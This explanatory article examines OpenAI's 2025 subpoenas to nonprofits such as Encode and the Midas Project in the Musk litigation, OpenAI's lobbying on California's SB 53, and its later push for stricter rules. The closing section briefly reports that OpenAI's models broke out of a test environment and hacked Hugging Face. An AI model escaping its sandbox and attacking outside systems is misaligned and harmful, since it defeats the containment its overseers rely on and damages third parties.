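Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised OpenAI more broadly" for its behaviour in discovery. The judge, Thomas S. Hixson, was overseeing discovery in the Musk case. He had already ordered OpenAI in July to hand over documents about Altman's brief removal as chief executive, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

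The August ruling was about Musk's offer for OpenAI. Quartz's *Elon Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg to help in bid for OpenAI* reports that on 9 July the court had allowed discovery into the offer because it might be inconsistent with Musk's theories in the first phase of the case. OpenAI then tried to get documents from Meta, because Musk had asked Zuckerberg about financing. Meta said OpenAI should get them from Musk. According to Reuters, Musk's lawyers said OpenAI already had his documents on the bid and called the rest "expansive discovery" that was irrelevant to the current phase. OpenAI replied that its requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years".

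Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that Hixson sided with Musk and Meta on 29 August and postponed the matter. According to Field, the court said it was reconsidering its earlier decision after seeing the scope of the discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

Hixson's criticism was that OpenAI had stretched its permission to investigate one subject, which resembles Calvin's complaint. But the dispute was between OpenAI, Musk and Meta, and none of the coverage suggests that Hixson was talking about Encode or SB 53. Calvin's phrase "more broadly" is consistent with this. Thezvi, however, told Kwon that the judge had admonished OpenAI for how far its discovery went beyond Encode's ties to competitors, which makes the ruling sound as though it were about the nonprofits.

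The order undercut request 9, the last one, which asked about bids for OpenAI and depended on the subject that Hixson had now postponed. But the request was reasonable when OpenAI served its subpoenas on Encode and Calvin in early August, because the July permission was still in effect. Request 7 never depended on the bid, so the order did not affect it.

Judges in this case lost patience with both sides, so a rebuke to OpenAI is weaker evidence of bad faith than it might be in another case. In late July, Judge Gonzalez Rogers briefly criticized both Musk and OpenAI in what Law360 called an "over-litigated" suit.

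### No motion to compel

OpenAI apparently never asked a judge to make Encode comply. Kwon wrote that discovery was closed "and that's that", which suggests the dispute never went to court. Law360's coverage of the case from May 2025 to February 2026 includes several disputes over evidence but no motion against Encode. News coverage can miss a minor motion, and under Rule 45 this one may have had to be filed in a different federal court, nearer to the recipient. Still, Calvin would have had good reason to mention it in his account.

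OpenAI treated Meta differently. It served Meta with a subpoena on 18 June, and Meta objected on 2 July. The companies' lawyers conferred four times, and about seven weeks after the objection, OpenAI asked the court to order Meta to comply.

OpenAI's demands to Meta included documents on any actual or potential restructuring of OpenAI, according to CTV News' *Musk sought Zuckerberg help for OpenAI bid, court filing shows*. This is close to request 6 in Encode's subpoena, which suggests that OpenAI's lawyers used similar language for very different targets. Meta told the judge that its communications on the subject were irrelevant "even as narrowed". So the process Kwon described is real, since OpenAI asked Meta for a lot, negotiated, and settled for a narrower request. If Calvin is right that OpenAI never answered Encode's objection, it didn't do the same with Encode.

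## Was it intimidation? The evidence on motive and effect

OpenAI went to court to get documents from Meta, but apparently not to get them from Encode. Perhaps it never much wanted Encode's documents, or perhaps its lawyers decided that a three-person nonprofit was not worth the trouble. People who have argued about the subpoenas tend to explain them in one of three ways:

- OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. If so, it would have chosen targets for the trouble they were causing, whether or not they had any connection with Musk, and asked for things that would hurt to hand over.
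- OpenAI sincerely suspected that Musk or another rival was behind its critics. If so, it would have started from some sign of a link, asked mainly about money and contacts, and kept pressing for answers.
- OpenAI's outside lawyers were aggressive and nobody at the company supervised them closely. If so, one would expect broad, near-identical demands to very different recipients, and some embarrassment among executives once the details came out.

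The idea about unsupervised lawyers comes from Timothy Lee, the journalist who called the tactics scorched-earth. According to thezvi, Lee recalled that a publication once asked him, as a freelancer, to promise to pay its legal bills if it was sued over his article. Its lawyers seemed to have suggested the clause, and nobody had pushed back. Lee did not think a lack of supervision would excuse OpenAI, since clients are responsible for the lawyers they hire. The explanations can overlap, because an executive who believes that a billionaire is directing his critics may not mind frightening them.

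### The other recipients

By 20 October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had said that OpenAI had subpoenaed them, according to Field. They were Encode, the Midas Project, the campaign group Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

The Midas Project, a watchdog on AI companies, is even smaller than Encode, with its founder, Tyler Johnston, as its only employee. It had published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a profit-seeking business, and had organised an open letter about the restructuring that drew more than 10,000 signatures. On the evening of 19 August, while Johnston was in California, his roommate texted him that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. The man was from a local firm, Smoking Gun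 Investigations. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the Midas Project.

OpenAI sent The Midas Project two of the open-ended demands it had sent Encode, one for a list of every funder and one for everything on OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston said in practice this meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. If OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he wrote, he would have happily answered "man I wish". The Midas Project's tax filing showed it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before.

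Kwon replied that after Musk sued, several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing his opposition to the restructuring. He said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, reports Johnston's answer that his group was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had said Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI "saintly in comparison". Nineteen months before October 2025 is March 2024, just after Musk first sued, so Kwon's dates are not as far off as Johnston implied. But a one-man group with that little money is unlikely to be a front for a billionaire.

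Michael Page, the former OpenAI employee and litigator, pointed out that LASST, Ekō and the Midas Project had not filed amicus briefs in the Musk case. Kwon's argument that Encode had inserted itself into the lawsuit could not apply to them. Page wrote that these groups and Encode had all campaigned against the restructuring. They had also all publicly criticised Musk.

This pattern fits intimidation, but it fits suspicion of ties to Musk almost as well. Musk was trying to block the restructuring, so anyone looking for his hidden allies would start with the other people trying to block it. But OpenAI seems to have had little other reason to suspect them. The San Francisco Foundation got a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Its chief impact officer, Judith Bell, told Field that the subpoena was a "fishing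 expedition" to find out the foundation's strategy.

The pattern fits less well with Calvin's emphasis on SB 53. Encode was one of the bill's three official sponsors, but the other two, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, are not among the seven known subpoena recipients. *SB 53* (2025), the Senate Rules Committee's analysis for the final Senate vote, lists nearly 50 supporters, including only three of the seven recipients: Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's subpoena to Johnston does not mention the bill. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, three days after Newsom signed SB 53, although OpenAI had served the institute's president, Max Tegmark, in August.

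So if OpenAI was trying to intimidate anyone, it was mainly the people fighting its restructuring. Johnston thought so too, and wondered whether OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to allow the change. But the timing is hard to interpret, because early August was also when OpenAI's lawyers had the court's permission to investigate Musk's bid.

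OpenAI did ask at least one other group about legislation. Field reports that it wanted LASST's documents on SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and on AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. Messages about a bill vetoed almost a year earlier would be of little use to a lobbyist. The request looks more like the work of a lawyer who went through each group's campaigns and asked for everything, which is roughly what Lee had in mind.

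### The evidence for a link to Musk

OpenAI had one solid reason for suspicion, because Musk really had looked for allies against it in surprising places. *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a court filing of 21 August in which OpenAI said that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing his bid for the company. The two men had been feuding for nearly a decade. If Musk would ask Zuckerberg for help, it was not unreasonable for OpenAI to wonder whom else he had asked. But neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent, and an approach to a fellow billionaire about buying a company is a weak reason to suspect a youth organisation.

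The evidence about CANI was much weaker. The Decoder reports that OpenAI suspected a connection with Musk because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners were an elderly couple who had named the company after the street, formerly Tesla Street, and said that "Elon doesn't know anything about it". This looks like a sincere mistake, since someone inventing a pretext would not choose one that a reporter could disprove by talking to the owners. It also suggests that OpenAI's standard of proof was very low.

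OpenAI's only grounds for suspecting Encode were the amicus brief and an indirect link through the Future of Life Institute. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, called Kwon's suspicion of a safety group that sided with Musk "ridiculous", because most people in AI safety were sceptical of OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure. He is right that Encode could have held this common opinion without a secret backer.

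There is more evidence for the broader suspicion that people with money in OpenAI's competitors took an interest in SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Senate's list of supporters includes the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of Pierre Omidyar, one of the Anthropic investors whom OpenAI suspected of funding its critics. But both endorsements were public, Anthropic would also have to obey the law, and neither endorsement shows that anyone paid Encode on a competitor's behalf.

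Nothing made public from discovery or the 2026 trial connects Musk with Encode. The trial is a poor test, because it dealt with only a few of Musk's claims and left the counterclaims for later (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), so OpenAI had little reason to bring up the nonprofits. A better test is the search that a judge ordered in September 2025 of the messages between Musk, Birchall and Zilis. Birchall manages Musk's money, so a payment to Encode might well have come up in those messages. OpenAI would have had good reason to mention it, although confidentiality rules could have prevented that. OpenAI's suspicion may have been sincere in August 2025, but it has since shown the public nothing to support it.

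### What OpenAI wanted from SB 53

Calvin said OpenAI had tried to "gut" the bill, while Kwon said the company "did not oppose" it. Both were talking largely about a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, less than two weeks after the earliest date OpenAI could have served Encode. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) never mentioned SB 53 by name. It recommended that California treat a developer of frontier models as compliant with the state's requirements if the developer either signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's code of practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

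OpenAI could have used both routes almost immediately. Lehane wrote that the company had announced the week before that it intended to sign the European code, and that it had formally committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for capabilities that matter to national security. OpenAI (2025) repeated the proposal in a public post the next day, so the lobbying was not secret.

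Lehane had reasonable arguments. He said that federal and international bodies could do tests that a state could not, including ones that require sensitive information, and that inconsistent rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. A company that signed the European code would also still have had substantial safety duties, but the code requires less publication than SB 53. The CAISI route was weaker still, because a voluntary testing agreement would have replaced a law whose main purpose was to make companies tell the public what they were doing.

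The law does contain a federal route, but a much narrower one. The text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, compares with Lehane's proposal like this:

| | OpenAI's proposal | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Duties covered | State requirements in general | Reporting of critical safety incidents only |
| Acceptable substitute | The European code or a similar framework, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | A federal law, regulation or guidance document that the Office of Emergency Services designates |
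| How strict the substitute must be | No stated test | Substantially equivalent to California's reporting rules, or stricter |
| What the company must do | Sign or enter into it | Declare its intention, then actually meet the federal standard; failure violates the California law |

Calvin's word "gut" fairly describes what the proposal would have done for OpenAI. He simplified it slightly by leaving out the European route and writing only that OpenAI wanted to waive the requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. Lehane might have accepted more conditions if the state had turned his letter into legislation, but as he wrote it, a signature would have been enough for a company to meet California's requirements.

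Kwon's "did not oppose" matches the formal record. The Senate committee's lists, which it verified on 9 September, show OpenAI neither for nor against the bill. Trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce formally opposed it. But Kwon was answering an accusation about what OpenAI had done, and a company can take no formal position on a bill while asking the governor to exempt it from nearly all of its requirements. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, says flatly that OpenAI had lobbied against the legislation.

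Lehane's later claim that OpenAI "worked to improve" the bill is harder to judge. Legislators made many changes in September to satisfy opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee did not say which changes, if any, OpenAI had asked for. The final bill also included a little of the harmonisation Lehane wanted, through a federal route for incident reports.

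Calvin's best circumstantial evidence of motive is that OpenAI was trying to change the bill in the same weeks that its lawyers were demanding the private messages of one of the bill's sponsors, which would have been useful to OpenAI. But nobody has shown that Lehane's team was involved in the subpoenas, and OpenAI says its legal team was in charge of them.

### Cost and criticism

The subpoena cost Encode fairly little because its lawyers worked for free, but The Midas Project fared worse financially. After the subpoena, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, "and that's another way of constraining speech." In Landymore's account, the problem was the news coverage of the subpoena, which Johnston had helped generate.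 But keeping quiet would have meant giving up his main way of fighting the subpoena.

The demands also threatened people who had trusted the groups. Johnston's material for The OpenAI Files included confidential conversations with former employees, and his files on the open letter held private information about people who had signed it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noted the irony of asking for such conversations when SB 53 protected whistleblowers. Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for and Encode handed over nothing, so the known damage to sources is small, but nobody knows how many people decided afterwards not to talk to either group.

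If the subpoenas were meant to stop SB 53, they failed. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, and Encode went on criticising OpenAI. Their failure is weak evidence about motive, since people can try to intimidate someone and fail. Bell worried instead that the fuss over the subpoenas would distract from the restructuring.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the company in a reply to Calvin on X. Writing at "possibly a risk to my whole career", he said that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI could not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He agreed with Kwon that Musk was out to get OpenAI, and he took no position on SB 53. But he thought whistleblower protections were important and commended Calvin for speaking up.

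Achiam compared the episode with OpenAI's nondisparagement crisis, which began when it emerged that the company had threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity unless they agreed not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, spoke out, and OpenAI backed down. Achiam concluded that OpenAI could lose people's trust if it even seemed to put "the little guy in our crosshairs". He wrote that power goes wrong through "many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback". That is closer to Lee's account of unsupervised lawyers than to Calvin's account of a deliberate campaign, although Achiam gave no sign of knowing how the subpoenas had come about.

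Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who resigned after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, was harsher. She praised some of OpenAI's safety work, such as its monitoring of models' reasoning, but said that "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work are really not" great. Her view deserves some weight because she knows the company well, but she is hardly neutral given her history with Altman, and she offered no new evidence about the subpoenas. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that almost nobody there knew this sort of thing was going on.

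Thezvi thought Kwon's response counted against the theory that the lawyers had acted unsupervised. If the lawyers had gone too far, OpenAI could have said so and apologised, as it had done over the nondisparagement agreements. Instead, Kwon defended the subpoenas twice. The point is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because companies rarely admit during a lawsuit that their lawyers overstepped. Kwon's posts do show that OpenAI's leadership was willing to defend the requests once it had read them, whoever drafted them.

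### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI has not publicly apologised to Encode or announced any change in how it uses subpoenas. In 2026, the Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the subpoenas among the reasons leaders of other nonprofits and foundations were uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that emerged from the restructuring.

OpenAI's position on California's laws has changed a great deal. In August 2026, a month after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be needed but would burden OpenAI's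 smaller competitors.

On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills (Nair, 2026). One would require independent risk assessments of AI, and another would set standards for AI auditors. A year earlier, legislators had removed independent audits from SB 53 to placate its opponents.
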